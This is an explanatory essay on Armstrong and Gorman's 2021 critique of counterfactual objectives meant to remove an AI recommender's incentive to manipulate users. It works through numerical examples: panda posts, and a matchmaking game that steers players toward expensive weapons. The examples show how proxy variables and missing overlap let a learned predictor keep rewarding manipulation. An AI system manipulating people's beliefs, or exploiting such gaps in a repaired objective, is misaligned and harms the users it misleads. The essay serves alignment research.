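# Armstrong and Gorman's "Counterfactual Control Incentives" (2021)

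## How to find a control incentive in a diagram and remove it

*Counterfactual control incentives*, a short post by Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman from early 2021 on the Alignment Forum (a website for AI alignment research), examines a method for stopping an AI system from manipulating its users. Designers score the system on what a person would have done if the system had not changed that person's opinions. Carey, Langlois and colleagues proposed the method for social media feeds in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020). They suggested rewarding a feed for the clicks that users would have made with their original opinions, so that the feed would gain nothing by changing those opinions. Armstrong and Gorman argue that this can fail when the variable that designers hold fixed shares information with one they leave free. Their example is a mobile game that steers new players towards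 expensive weapons.

The 2020 paper formally defines a control incentive, which is roughly an agent's reason to influence something because doing so benefits the agent. It also gives a theorem for spotting one in a diagram and, in section 5.2, briefly proposes a way to redesign a content recommender. Armstrong and Gorman adopt the definition and the diagrams but dispute the proposal, though readers sometimes mistake their post for an attack on the idea of a control incentive.

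### The recommender as a diagram

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Each node stands for a variable. One node is the agent's decision, and another is its utility, which the agent tries to maximize. An arrow into the decision node marks something the agent knows when it chooses, while every other arrow runs from a cause to an effect. No path along the arrows returns to its starting node.

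In the example from section 5.2, a system picks posts for a social media user and tries to maximise clicks over some period. The user arrives with *original opinions*, of which the system has a model. On the basis of that model the system chooses the *posts to show*, which is the decision. The posts and the original opinions together produce the user's *influenced opinions*. *Clicks*, the utility, depend on the posts and on the influenced opinions. So the posts affect clicks directly, because people click on what they already like, and they also affect clicks along this path:

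posts to show → influenced opinions → clicks

This path is the worrying one. Carey and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that reinforcement learning changes the user "in a way that makes you more predictable". They add that an emotional user may be easier to predict, and so may yield a higher click rate.

A diagram has no numbers in it, so to calculate anything, one gives every node except the decision a structural function, a rule that sets the node's value from its parents' values and its own noise term. All the chance in the model comes from these noise terms, which are independent of one another. The agent's policy supplies the rule for the decision, and the noise terms then determine the value of every node. This lets one rerun the same user, with the same moods and the same luck, under different posts and compare the results.

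In a series of comments under Armstrong and Gorman's post, Koen Holtman gave a numerical example of a user's behavior. The system chooses five posts in advance. Each post ends with a link to the next, and the user either clicks it or leaves the site. The user clicks a link to a cat post with probability 0.5 and a link to a first panda post with probability 0.4. But clicking on a panda post changes the user's opinion of pandas, and the user then always clicks further panda links.

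Five cat posts give 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.063 + 0.031, or about 0.97 expected clicks. With five panda posts, the user has a 60% chance of leaving at once and otherwise clicks all five links, which gives 0.4 × 5 = 2.0 expected clicks, so a system that maximises real clicks will show panda posts.

### What counts as a control incentive

Pandas win here because they change the user's mind, and the formal definition lets us compute whether that is the reason. Everitt and others had earlier tested for an incentive by asking whether an agent would gain from being given control of a variable. By that standard, a chess program has an incentive to control whether its opponent resigns immediately, even though no move it can make will cause the resignation. Carey and colleagues wanted to count only the influence an agent actually has.

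Their tool is the nested counterfactual. Write $D$ for the decision, $U$ for the utility, $X$ for the variable in question and $d$ for some decision the agent might have made instead. $X_d$ is the value that $X$ would have taken under $d$. $U_{X_d}$ is then the utility if $X$ took that value and all else stayed as it was, including the actual decision wherever it acts by other routes. One computes it in two runs with the same noise:

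1. Run the model with $d$ as the decision and write down the value of $X$.
2. Run it again with the actual decision, overwrite $X$ with the value from the earlier run, and read off the utility.

Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the same calculation more plainly by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through $X$ and one that affects it in every other way. If changing the first copy changes the utility, the agent has a control incentive on $X$.

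For Holtman's user, let the actual decision be to show five panda posts, let $d$ be to show five cat posts, and let $X$ be the user's opinion of pandas throughout the sequence. Cat posts don't change that opinion, so $U_{X_d}$ is the number of clicks on five panda posts from a user whose opinion of pandas stays at its starting level. Its expected value is 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + 0.026 + 0.010, or about 0.66. The actual expected number of clicks is 2.0, and opinion change accounts for the other 1.34.

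The definition generalises this comparison. There is a control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, there is a decision context $pa_D$ with non-zero probability and an alternative decision $d$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid pa_D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid pa_D].$$

The decision context is whatever the agent observes before it chooses, which for the recommender is its model of the user's original opinions. A single context is enough, so a feed that gains from changing the opinions of only one type of user still has the incentive. The phrase "every optimal policy" matters more, because the definition would not apply if the agent had an equally good policy whose payoff did not depend on influencing $X$. In Holtman's example, five pandas is the only optimal sequence, so the gap between 0.66 and 2.0 is enough to show the incentive.

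The inequality is "not equal" rather than "less than" because overwriting $X$ can also raise the utility, by pairing the actual decision with a value of $X$ that this decision might never have produced. The later *Agent Incentives* (2021) calls a control incentive an "instrumental control incentive", and Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, extends the definition from single variables to sets of them.

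### The path test

Computing nested counterfactuals for every variable in a system is laborious, and often impossible because the structural functions are unknown. Carey and colleagues prove that the diagram alone gives a partial answer. A diagram with one decision is compatible with a control incentive on $X$ if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through or ends at $X$. In the recommender, influenced opinions are on such a path and clicks are at its end. Original opinions are not on the path, because the user formed them before the posts appeared.

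Soundness, one half of the theorem, means that whatever the numbers, there is no control incentive on $X$ unless a path runs from the decision through $X$ to the utility. Without such a path, either the decision cannot affect $X$, so $X_d$ is $X$, or $X$ cannot affect the utility, so overwriting $X$ does not change the utility. In both cases $U_{X_d}$ equals $U$, and the two expectations are equal.

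Completeness is the converse: if a diagram has a path, then *some* model with that diagram has the incentive. To prove this, Carey and colleagues construct a model in which every variable is 0 or 1. Each node on the path copies the node before it, and all other nodes are stuck at 0, so the utility equals the decision. The only optimal policy is to choose 1, which earns 1. Overwriting $X$ with the value it would have had under the choice 0 lowers the utility to 0, so this model has a control incentive on $X$. The proof leaves open whether a particular system with the same diagram has one.

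A small change to Holtman's numbers shows that a diagram can contain the path without there being a control incentive. Suppose that a user who has come to like pandas clicks on further panda links with probability 0.6 instead of 1. The diagram is the same, and opinion change still makes panda posts more popular. But five panda posts now bring in only about 0.92 clicks, against 0.97 for cats, so the best policy is to show cats, and the user's opinion of pandas doesn't affect how often they click on cats.

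If the diagram is right, a missing path proves that there is no control incentive. A path that is present is a reason to look closer. The test also doesn't measure how much influence the agent has, which Everitt and colleagues list as an open question.

### Cutting the path

In the repair in section 5.2, after using the test to find the path from posts through influenced opinions to clicks, a designer looks for an arrow to remove. Carey and colleagues concede that little can be done about the arrow from posts to opinions, since reading sometimes changes people's minds. The arrow from opinions to clicks also describes how people behave, but the designer decides whether the system maximises real clicks.

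The designer therefore scores the system on the number of clicks that a predictor expects, given the posts and the model of the user's *original* opinions. Real clicks no longer enter the score. In the new diagram, no path of arrows leads from influenced opinions to the utility, so by the soundness half of the theorem there can be no control incentive on them.

Armstrong and Gorman call this construction a "counterfactual incentive", though "counterfactual objective" is less confusing, because it is a thing to be maximised. In a footnote they spell out how a system would compute it. Write $O_0$ for the original opinions and $O$ for the influenced ones. From its records the system learns how likely each number of clicks is for people who hold opinion $o$ and see posts $d$. It then defines the counterfactual utility $U^c$ by

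$$P(U^c = u \mid D = d,\, O_0 = o) := P(U = u \mid D = d,\, O = o).$$

In words, the system learns how people with a given current opinion respond to the posts, then applies what it learned as if each user still held their original opinion. The right-hand side is an ordinary conditional probability, which the system can estimate from data.

With original opinions held fixed, the cats in Holtman's example still score 0.97, because they never changed anyone's mind, while the pandas fall from 2.0 to 0.66. The agent therefore shows cats, and the platform loses about one expected click per sequence, roughly half of what it could have had. Holtman describes this effect as a kind of myopia, in which the agent puts less effort into manipulating the user than would be optimal for getting clicks. As Carey points out, the agent still has an incentive to increase the hypothetical clicks, which keeps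 it delivering content that people want.

The outcome depends on the numbers. If newcomers clicked on panda posts with probability 0.6, those posts would score 1.38 even with opinions held fixed. The agent would then show them and change opinions, even though it had no incentive to change them.

### Training the predictor

Redrawing the diagram is easier than getting the prediction right. The new objective uses predicted clicks, and Carey and colleagues warn that the prediction must not include the effect of opinion change. Holtman's user shows how easily it can. Suppose an engineer fits the predictor to records of complete panda sequences by counting how often people clicked on a panda link. On average, each user sees 2.6 links (the opening one, plus four more in the 40% of cases where they click it) and clicks on 2.0 of them, so the predictor learns a click rate of 0.77 for panda posts.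 Most of those clicks came from people whose minds had already changed, but the predictor does not distinguish them from the rest.

| Sequence | Real expected clicks | Score with original opinions held fixed | Score from the pooled records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five cat posts | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five panda posts | 2.00 | 0.66 | 2.44 |

On the pooled records, pandas score even better than they do in reality, so the agent goes back to showing them. The diagram would still have no path through influenced opinions, but it would be a false description of the system, because the opinion change has entered the score through the training data.

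Carey and colleagues suggest two remedies. The predictor could assume that posts are independent of one another, or it could learn from users who have each seen only one post. Holtman objects that independence does not hold in practice, and the pooled records support this objection. Using a single click rate for all panda posts assumes independence, and it produced the figure of 0.77. Training on one post per user works because each user sees the panda link with their original opinion intact, so the predictor learns the correct 0.4. However, Holtman notes that this discards most of the available data, which may make the recommender much worse, whether measured by profit or by user satisfaction.

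Another practical difficulty is that the method assumes the system has a fairly accurate model of what each person thought before the posts appeared. Real recommenders have click records, and Holtman expects that they would have to pool these across many users, for instance by sorting people into interest groups. Such coarse data makes it hard to distinguish what someone thought before five posts from what they thought after them.

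Carey's later version of the fix rewards the system for a slightly different target, the clicks that the user would give after viewing inert content, meaning posts that don't change the user's preferences. Nobody can observe those clicks directly, because users act on the opinions they actually have, and no experiment can recover them without further assumptions. Carey cites 2022 work by Carroll and colleagues that gives one such set of assumptions, which lets a system infer the hypothetical clicks from gradual shifts in behaviour over long sequences of interaction.

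Carey and colleagues also noted in the original proposal that the absence of an incentive on one variable matters in practice only if no other variable acts as a proxy for it. Otherwise, an incentive on the proxy can lead the agent to the same decisions as an incentive on the protected variable.

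## How the fix fails when two variables carry the same information

In the mobile game that Armstrong and Gorman use as their example, the proxy is what a player has learned about fighting. The game sells weapons, and a matchmaking system picks each new player's first opponent to get the player to spend as much as possible. It can pair the newcomer with a stronger player who carries an expensive weapon. The newcomer loses, concludes that the weapon was the reason, and buys it.

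Armstrong and Gorman cite a patent application for this, Activision's *System and method for driving microtransactions in multiplayer video games* (2016). Its first claim covers software that finds an item relevant to a player who does not own it, finds a second player who does, and matches the two "to encourage purchase of the in-game item". Armstrong and Gorman added the newcomer's defeat; the application only suggests that a junior player may wish to emulate an expert. The US patent office granted the patent in October 2017, with claims that add a step recording whether the player bought the item, the sort of data a spending predictor would learn from. According to Gwaltney's *Activision Patent Encourages Microtransaction Spending Through Matchmaking* (2017), Activision called the patent exploratory and said that it had not put the system into any game.

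### What "everything else being equal" has to list

$D$ is the choice of opponent, $R_0$ is the player's original ranking of the weapons, $R$ is the ranking after the match, and $U$ is the money spent. The match changes $R$, and $R$ changes $U$, so the system has a control incentive on $R$. The fix, as with the social media feed, is to score each match on a predictor's estimate of spending with $R_0$ in place of $R$, "everything else being equal".

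Armstrong and Gorman think the phrase "all else equal" hides the difficulty. They compare it to a partial derivative, which has no meaning until you know which other variables stay fixed. For example, if you widen a square slightly and keep its height, the area grows. If you keep its perimeter instead, the height shrinks and the area barely changes. The effect of width on area, "all else equal", therefore depends on whether height or perimeter stays fixed.

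In the game, the arrow from $D$ to $U$ represents every effect an opponent has on spending other than through the rankings. Armstrong and Gorman give one of these other routes its own node, $K$, which represents the player's knowledge of how to play. In their new diagram, the opponent affects spending only through $K$ and $R$. The objective becomes the spending that would follow if $R$ returned to $R_0$ while $K$ kept its value from after the match.

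### A longsword and a flashy sword

In the version of the game where the fix works, the shop sells a wooden spoon, a longsword and the Flaming Poisoning Raging Sword of Doom. The spoon is inferior, and the two swords are equally good. New players know this, but the flashy sword costs much more. The system can choose between two equally strong opponents, one with a longsword and one with the flashy sword. The player learns from either opponent that swords are useful, so $K$ is the same. Only the opponent with the flashy sword changes $R$, by convincing the player that the expensive sword wins fights.

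The post gives no prices, so this example assumes the longsword costs 5 coins and the flashy sword costs 20. Players who meet the longsword spend 5, and players who meet the flashy sword spend 20. Scoring the flashy match requires the spending of someone who knows that swords are useful and still holds the original ranking. Everyone who met the longsword fits that description, and they all spent 5. Both matches therefore score 5, which removes the incentive to manipulate.

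But a tie also gives the system no reason to avoid the flashy opponent. Armstrong and Gorman concede in a footnote that such objectives "often allow bad policies to be chosen" and remove only part of the incentive towards them.

The good result also depends on the diagram having no direct arrow from the opponent to spending. The calculation uses the spending of players who met one opponent to score a match with another, which is valid only if the opponent affects spending solely through $K$ and $R$. Holtman redraws the diagram in a comment and keeps a direct arrow. With that arrow, the predictor needs $D$ as an input, but no player has ever met the flashy sword and kept the original ranking. A predictor could therefore attribute the extra 15 coins to the opponent rather than the ranking and still fit every record, and it would then score the flashy match at 20.

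The formula in the post's footnote has this problem because it conditions on the decision. In the game's notation, it defines the score of a match $d$ by $P(U \mid D = d, R = r_0)$, where $r_0$ is the original ranking. For the flashy opponent, that condition has probability zero, so the formula is undefined even in the example that works. The example works because the diagram lets us drop $D$ from the condition.

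### A longsword and a mace

In a variant of the example, a Flaming Poisoning Raging Mace of Doom replaces the flashy sword. It is also expensive and no better than the longsword, but people fight differently with a mace. A player who loses to one starts to learn how to use it, so the choice of opponent changes both $K$ and $R$.

The system encounters only two kinds of player. Some know about swords, hold the original ranking and buy a longsword, while the others know about maces, overrate the mace and buy it. The predictor can score the mace match only with a player who knows about maces and holds the original ranking, and no such player exists.

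Armstrong and Gorman describe two predictors that fit the records equally well. One predicts spending from rankings, and the fix works as intended. The other predicts spending from knowledge and never uses $R$, so replacing $R$ with $R_0$ changes nothing. Knowledge is then a proxy for rankings that is perfectly accurate for every real player and fails only for the imaginary player on whom the objective depends.

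A little algebra fills in the cases between. Let $R$ be 1 if the player overrates the mace and 0 otherwise, and let $K$ be 1 for mace knowledge and 0 for sword knowledge. With the same illustrative prices, every predictor of the form

$$\hat{U} = 5 + 15\,[(1-w)R + wK]$$

gives 5 for the longsword players and 20 for the mace players, whatever the weight $w$. For mace knowledge with the original ranking it gives $5 + 15w$.

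| Player | Actual spending | Predictor using rankings ($w=0$) | Equal weights ($w=0.5$) | Predictor using knowledge ($w=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sword knowledge, original ranking | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Mace knowledge, mace overrated | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Mace knowledge, original ranking | no such player | 5 | 12.5 | 20 |

The longsword match always scores 5, so the system prefers the mace match whenever $w$ is positive. The two matches tie when $w$ is zero. A negative $w$ would make the system avoid the mace match. This is also consistent with the records, but it would mean that learning to use a mace makes people spend less.

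Mutual information, which measures how much you learn about one variable by knowing another, differs between the two versions of the game. It is zero with the flashy sword, because $K$ never varies. If half the players meet the mace and half the longsword, it is one bit, the most that two yes-or-no variables can share.

### Which variable the predictor uses

The records do not determine $w$, so its value depends on the training method. One common rule picks the fitting linear predictor with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, and gradient descent that starts from zero reaches the same predictor. It splits the 15 coins evenly and gives the 12.5 in the table. But that figure depends on how an engineer happens to record the variables. If $K$ takes the values 0 and 3 instead of 0 and 1, the same rule scores the mace match at 18.5. The score is 6.5 if $R$ takes those values instead, and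 manipulation scores highest in all three cases.

When two features predict a label equally well, a neural network can rely more on the one that is easier to extract. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) trained networks on artificial data with two features, each of which indicated the correct label 90% of the time. When they amplified one feature in the input to make it easier to extract, the networks relied more on that feature than on the other. With enough amplification, this happened even when the amplified feature was the less reliable of the two. Similarly, an image classifier given a coloured circle and a coloured square relied more on whichever shape covered more of the picture.

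Linear models showed little of this bias, but the two features in those experiments were only partly correlated, so the data determined the best linear weights. In the mace game, the two variables carry the same information, and more than one set of weights fits the data equally well.

I would guess that knowledge is the easier variable in a real game, though that is an inference and nobody has tested it.

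Game logs show which moves a player practises, but a ranking exists only in the player's mind, so the system would have to estimate it from behaviour.

Testing the predictor on new players would not reveal the problem, because none of them has the missing combination either. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documents the same problem in medical imaging, language processing and other fields. One training pipeline could produce many predictors that had equally strong test results but behaved very differently in deployment. It is also hard to predict which feature a network will use. In experiments with bird photographs, *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a measure of how available a feature is can miss a shortcut that the network learns after another one.

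### The overlap condition

Causal inference has a name for what the mace game lacks. Hernán and Robins's textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) calls it positivity, and other authors call it overlap. To learn what would happen if everyone received a treatment $a$, one needs

$$\Pr[A = a \mid L = l] > 0$$

for every value $l$ that occurs in the population, where $L$ stands for the variables one has to adjust for. Their example is heart transplants. If doctors always give a heart to patients in critical condition, the data contain nothing about how critical patients would fare without one. In the game, the "treatment" is having the original ranking, and $L$ is whatever stays equal, here mace knowledge.

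If $K$ and $R$ are independent and each of their values has positive probability, then every combination of values does too, so zero mutual information guarantees overlap. The converse is false, because two variables can share a great deal of information even when every combination has positive probability.

Overlap becomes harder to achieve when a designer lists more variables to avoid leaving any unstated. Ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 combinations, and each combination that occurs must include some players with the original ranking. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, studied strict overlap, which requires the probability of each treatment to stay a fixed distance above zero. They proved that this condition limits how much the compared groups can differ on average, and that the limit tightens as the number of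 variables grows.

### Players who see the mace and keep their ranking

With enough players, some of the missing combinations will probably appear. For example, Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who never notices how powerful the weapons are, so keeps the original ranking, but buys the mace for its looks.

Suppose 1,000 players meet the mace and 10 of them keep their original ranking. Of those 10, 8 buy the mace for its looks and 2 buy a longsword, so their average spending is (8 × 20 + 2 × 5) / 10 = 17. The system therefore scores the mace match at 17 and the longsword match at 5, and it shows the mace to everyone because of 10 unusual players.

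The main problem with the estimate is that the 10 players are unlike the other 990. If the others would all have bought a longsword with their original ranking unchanged, the correct average over all 1,000 players is 5.12. Sampling error is a smaller problem, even with only 10 players. A standard 95% interval for the share who buy the mace runs from about 49% to 94%, which puts the score between 12 and 19, still well above 5. A million more players would include more artists and leave the estimate near 17.

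Hernán and Robins treat this as a separate condition called exchangeability, which requires the people who received a treatment to be good stand-ins for those who did not. Data can sometimes confirm overlap, but they cannot confirm exchangeability because nobody observes what the other 990 would have bought.

Armstrong and Gorman conclude that the system's behaviour becomes unpredictable and may turn out crazy or surprisingly sensible. As an example of sensible behaviour, they cite an earlier post by Armstrong, *JFK was not assassinated*, about an agent that gives the assassination a probability of zero. At first the agent behaves absurdly, and if it were in charge of security in Dallas, it would send the bodyguards home. Faced with the evidence, it suspects a vast conspiracy, but after years of finding no trace of one, it settles on a single undetectable miracle, and from then on its predictions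 match everybody else's. An agent's response to a near-impossible assumption depends on how it explains that assumption, and in the game the most likely explanation for an unchanged ranking is an unusual player.

### Two ways to average over knowledge

The post describes its objective in words and defines it by a formula, and the two can disagree. The formula, $P(U \mid D = d, R = r_0)$, looks only at players who met opponent $d$ and kept their ranking. Splitting those players up by what they learned gives

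$$\sum_k P(U \mid d, k, r_0)\, P(k \mid d, r_0).$$

The words, with $K$ "being unchanged", suggest that knowledge should stay as the match leaves it in players generally:

$$\sum_k P(U \mid d, k, r_0)\, P(k \mid d).$$

The formula and the version in words differ only in their weights, but the weights can matter a lot. Suppose 900 of 1,000 players who meet the mace learn to use it and 100 pay no attention. Only 90 of the learners keep their original ranking, and they spend 14 coins on average. Of the 100 who pay no attention, 90 keep their ranking, and they spend 5. Learners therefore make up half of the players with the original ranking, so the formula gives 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 5 = 9.5. They make up nine in ten of all players who met the mace, so the version in words gives 0.9 × 14 + 0.1 × 5 = 13.1.

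The formula and the version in words agree if, among players who met the same opponent, keeping the ranking is unrelated to what a player learned. They also agree if knowledge makes no difference to spending once the opponent and the ranking are fixed. Otherwise they will usually differ. The formula needs only one player who met the mace and kept the original ranking, while the version in words needs such players at every level of knowledge that the mace match produces. If all 900 learners had changed their ranking, the version in words would have no answer, but the formula would still give a score of 5, based entirely on people who paid no attention.

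In his April 2021 follow-up post, *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow*, Armstrong acknowledges that the earlier post used an "evidential" counterfactual (ordinary conditioning). In his main example, a judge tells a juror to assume that the accused took no part in a gang brawl. The juror has seen the accused's gang tattoo and knows that every member of the gang took part. Conditioning on the judge's assumption makes strange explanations more likely, such as a mad tattooist who marks people in their sleep, which affects the juror's view of the case. Armstrong writes that the main problems in the earlier post were variants of this one. A "causal" counterfactual would set the ranking directly and cut its link to whatever normally produces it, so an unchanged ranking would no longer be evidence that the player is an artist or wasn't watching.

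The version in words is closer to this causal reading. Statisticians use a similar quantity, the controlled direct effect, when they study how an exposure affects an outcome. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* (Nguyen, Schmid and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the effect of the exposure when the variable on the route to the outcome is fixed at one value. Here it would be the 8.1 coins by which the mace match beats the longsword match when everyone's ranking is fixed at $r_0$. But that reading is valid only if the players who kept their ranking resemble the other players with the same knowledge, so the artists remain a problem.

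### Is the failure generic?

Armstrong and Gorman write that mutual information between $K$ and $R$ will "generically" undermine the repair, and support this with an argument in a footnote. A manipulative match raises spending through $R$ and also leaves typical traces in $K$, so a system with no information about $R$ learns that those traces go with high spending. Giving the system $R$ as well, and holding $R$ at $r_0$, may weaken this correlation. One can design cases in which it disappears completely, but Armstrong and Gorman see no reason to expect that in general.

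This argument is incomplete as a proof. "Generically" suggests that the exceptions are rare coincidences, like a weight that equals exactly zero. That is fair in the mace game, where nothing in the records favours $w = 0$, but not when the variables overlap. Suppose spending depends on rankings alone and 95 of every 100 players who learn the mace also come to overrate it. $K$ and $R$ share a lot of information, yet the other five players all spend 5 coins, and a flexible predictor with enough data on such players will learn to ignore $K$. The correlation disappears because there is no arrow from knowledge to spending, so it would disappear for any other prices or percentages too.

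The footnote also doesn't show that a surviving correlation leads to a manipulative choice. If the system had a third, harmless match that scored 8, it would choose the mace match only for $w$ above 0.2. And if knowledge does affect spending, because people buy weapons they know how to use, a high score for the mace match may be a correct prediction.

The claim looks much stronger if $R$ is measured with error, which the footnote does not discuss. Suppose 1,000 players learned the mace, of whom 950 overrate it and spend 20 coins each, while the other 50 do not and spend 5. If the system misreads one ranking in ten, it will record an original ranking for 95 of the 950 and 45 of the 50. Those 140 players spend 15.2 coins on average, so the mace match scores 15.2 instead of the correct 5, even though every combination occurs and knowledge has no effect on spending. More data would not help,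 because the number of misread players would grow in proportion.

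## What the absence of a control incentive guarantees

In the comments on Armstrong and Gorman's post, Tom Everitt, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, accepted much of their criticism. He agreed that an agent with no control incentive on a variable may still change that variable as a side effect. He wrote that the concept captures the agent's instrumental goals, meaning the things it brings about because they help it score well. He and his co-authors had therefore started to call it an "instrumental control incentive", to distinguish it from control as a side effect.

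Armstrong replied that Gorman liked the new name and thought it was closer to the language of control theory. But he said the danger went beyond side effects. When variables share information, the agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the protected variable. Everitt agreed that there might be "some interesting subtleties" there but did not discuss them further.

Everitt and Armstrong were describing different agents. Everitt's has a correct model and so knows the score the objective gives each match, while Armstrong's must learn those scores from records.

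### A side effect with a perfect model

When no path runs from the match through the ranking $R$ to the score, an agent with a correct model would score just as well if its choice had no effect on $R$, but its choice may still affect $R$.

For example, suppose that knowledge now affects spending in the mace game. The longsword still costs 5 coins and the mace 20. Practising with a mace leads 40% of players to buy one even if they keep their original ranking, because it is the weapon they know how to use. The other 60% buy a longsword. Suppose also that the agent knows all this and has nothing to estimate.

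With rankings held at their original value, the mace match scores 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 5 = 11 and the longsword match scores 5, so the only optimal policy is to show every newcomer the mace. Every newcomer then overrates it and actually spends 20.

If we overwrite $R$ with the ranking that the longsword match would have produced, the score stays at 11, because it does not depend on $R$. If we overwrite the player's knowledge $K$ in the same way, the score falls to 5. By definition, then, the agent has a control incentive on $K$ but not on $R$, yet every optimal policy distorts $R$.

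The agent's preference for the mace match over the longsword doesn't depend on the figure being 40%. If a share $p$ of players would buy the mace with their original ranking, the mace match scores $5 + 15p$, which beats the longsword for any $p$ above zero. The agent's other options matter more. If a harmless third match scored 12, the agent would pick it and leave everybody's ranking alone.

### The agent that learns from records

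The example for Armstrong's claim is a slightly richer game, in which some matches distort rankings more than others. Suppose two equally strong mace opponents teach the same skills. The plain one leads half of the players to overrate the mace, and the showy one leads all of them to do so. Players who overrate the mace watch a replay of their defeat, and nobody else does. The replay does not affect spending. As before, 40% of the players who learn the mace and keep their original ranking buy it.

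In the records, watching the replay and overrating the mace always occur together. The predictor can therefore use the replay as a proxy for the ranking, as it used knowledge in the original game.

| Match | Real expected spending | Score with a correct model | Score with a predictor that uses the replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Plain mace opponent | 15.5 | 11 | 15.5 |
| Showy mace opponent | 20 | 11 | 20 |

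The agent with the correct model is indifferent between the two mace opponents. Either choice distorts some rankings, but the agent has no reason to prefer the greater distortion, so a small practical advantage, such as a shorter wait for plain opponents, would settle the choice. The agent that learned from the records picks the showy opponent because that match changes the most minds. Its scores equal real spending, so it chooses as it would have without the repair.

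I think this is the best reading of Armstrong's "as if". It is consistent with what Everitt wrote, since the learned score doesn't depend on $R$ either. But "side effect" suggests something incidental, and here the agent chooses the match by how much it distorts.

Better data, such as records of players who watched the replay for some other reason, could correct the learned score, but no amount of data would change the 11 in the first example, because 11 is the right answer to the designer's question.

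### The 2020 warning about proxies

Both examples fit the warning about proxies that Carey and colleagues gave a year before the post. An incentive on rankings led the agent to the mace before the repair, and an incentive on knowledge, or on the replay, still leads it to the mace afterwards.

The warning is two sentences long and comes with no example. Armstrong and Gorman add that the repair can itself turn a variable into a proxy. The replay doesn't influence what anyone buys, and it affects the score only because the predictor uses it as an input. A designer who draws a diagram of how players behave would therefore leave out the arrow from the replay to the score, and would find no incentive on the replay. The designer would find one if the diagram showed the predictor's inputs, since it would then include that arrow.

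The 2021 version, *Agent Incentives*, states explicitly that instrumental control incentives do not cover side effects. Its example is a variable that all optimal policies affect in a particular way, even though no path leads from it to any utility node. $R$ is such a variable after the repair. The inequality in the definition and the path test are the same as in 2020, but the new definition ties the incentive to a single decision context.

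The passage on the recommender also changed, and now proposes a separately trained model of the user's preferences, which could learn how many clicks each post would get if offered on its own. It still warns that the click prediction must not include the effect of changed opinions, but the general sentence about proxies is gone. That is a pity, because the narrower warning would not lead anyone to look for a variable like the replay.

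### Disputes over the game diagram

Koen Holtman, whose panda example appeared earlier, found the game a strange way to analyse the problem. He couldn't tell whether the harm was that the system maximises purchases or that it manipulates the player's rankings. If it was only the purchases, he wrote, the discussion of correlation was unnecessary. The post makes most sense if the harm is the manipulation. In the 40% example, the objective permits the extra spending that comes from practice, but its designer could still object to every player ending up with a false belief.

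Holtman also thought the diagram was drawn oddly. Armstrong and Gorman let knowledge and rankings vary together without an arrow between them, but he would add one to make the connection explicit. He would keep the direct arrow from the opponent to spending because an opponent might win and then steal everything the player owns, forcing the player to buy replacements. This is a fair criticism of the game as a model of real games, but the flashy sword example already showed that the direct arrow makes the repair less reliable.

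Another commenter pointed out that the post does not refute the path test. The calculations above confirm this, since the test finds no control incentive on $R$ and overwriting $R$ changes nothing. The same commenter also noted, correctly, that an arrow with no node on it may leave out a variable on which the agent has a control incentive. If $K$ is missing from the diagram, the test can still be correct about $R$, but nobody will think to apply it to $K$.

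The commenter suggested that the counterexample would no longer hold if the opponent also affected spending in another way. The designer could then hold both rankings and knowledge at their original values, and the agent would still have something to maximise. This works with a correct model. If the other route adds the same amount for both opponents, the two matches tie, and the agent gains nothing from the mace. A learning agent, however, would need records of players who met the mace and whose ranking and knowledge both stayed the same. No such records exist, so the predictor could again attribute the extra spending to the opponent.

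Holtman objected to this suggestion for a different reason. He argued that a path through a node can always be replaced by a single arrow that gives equivalent predictions, so the number of nodes on a path reflects only the modeller's chosen level of detail. He is right about nodes with a single arrow leading out of them. In the 40% example, one can delete $K$, let spending depend directly on the opponent and the ranking, and still get 11.

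The argument fails when a node influences two others. If Holtman's extra arrow runs from knowledge to rankings, then $K$ affects both $R$ and spending. Deleting $K$ leaves $R$ and spending with a shared source of randomness, which the framework rules out by requiring independent noise terms. The scores can also change. In the earlier example with inattentive players, ignoring knowledge gave 9.5 and averaging over it gave 13.1. So whether to draw $K$ is partly a matter of taste, but only if $K$ is not a common cause of the remaining variables.

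Holtman's work on counterfactual planning uses different terms for the gap between incentive and influence. Removing a path eliminates a "direct incentive" but may leave "indirect incentives" that act through other paths. He also prefers to say that the technique *suppresses* an incentive rather than removes it. These terms are helpful in the mace game, because the path through knowledge remains after the repair and still leads to distorted rankings.

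### Impact incentives

Carey's 2024 thesis defines side effects separately. Carey considers a recommender that doesn't intend to change users' preferences but does so anyway, because the persuasive videos happen to be ones that users would have clicked on from the start. The thesis cites several other works by Armstrong but not the post, and *Agent Incentives* doesn't cite the post either.

To define an impact incentive, one chooses a baseline policy $\pi'$, a distance function $\delta$ and a threshold $c > 0$. Write $X^{\pi}$ for the value that $X$ takes when the agent follows policy $\pi$. The agent has an impact incentive on $X$ if every optimal policy $\pi$ satisfies

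$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(X^{\pi}, X^{\pi'})\big] > c.$$

In words, doing the job optimally forces $X$ away from where the baseline would have left it. It doesn't matter whether the agent gains from the change. (The printed definition restricts $X$ to variables that the decision cannot affect. This must be a slip, since the thesis goes on to prove that such variables never have an impact incentive.)

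A diagram admits an impact incentive on $X$ if and only if $X$ and some utility node are both downstream of the decision, even if no path to the utility runs through $X$. If $X$ is not downstream, no policy can change it. If no utility is downstream, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, whose distance from itself is zero. For the converse, Carey builds a model in which both $X$ and the utility copy a decision of 0 or 1. Every optimal policy chooses 1, so it differs from a baseline that always chooses 0.

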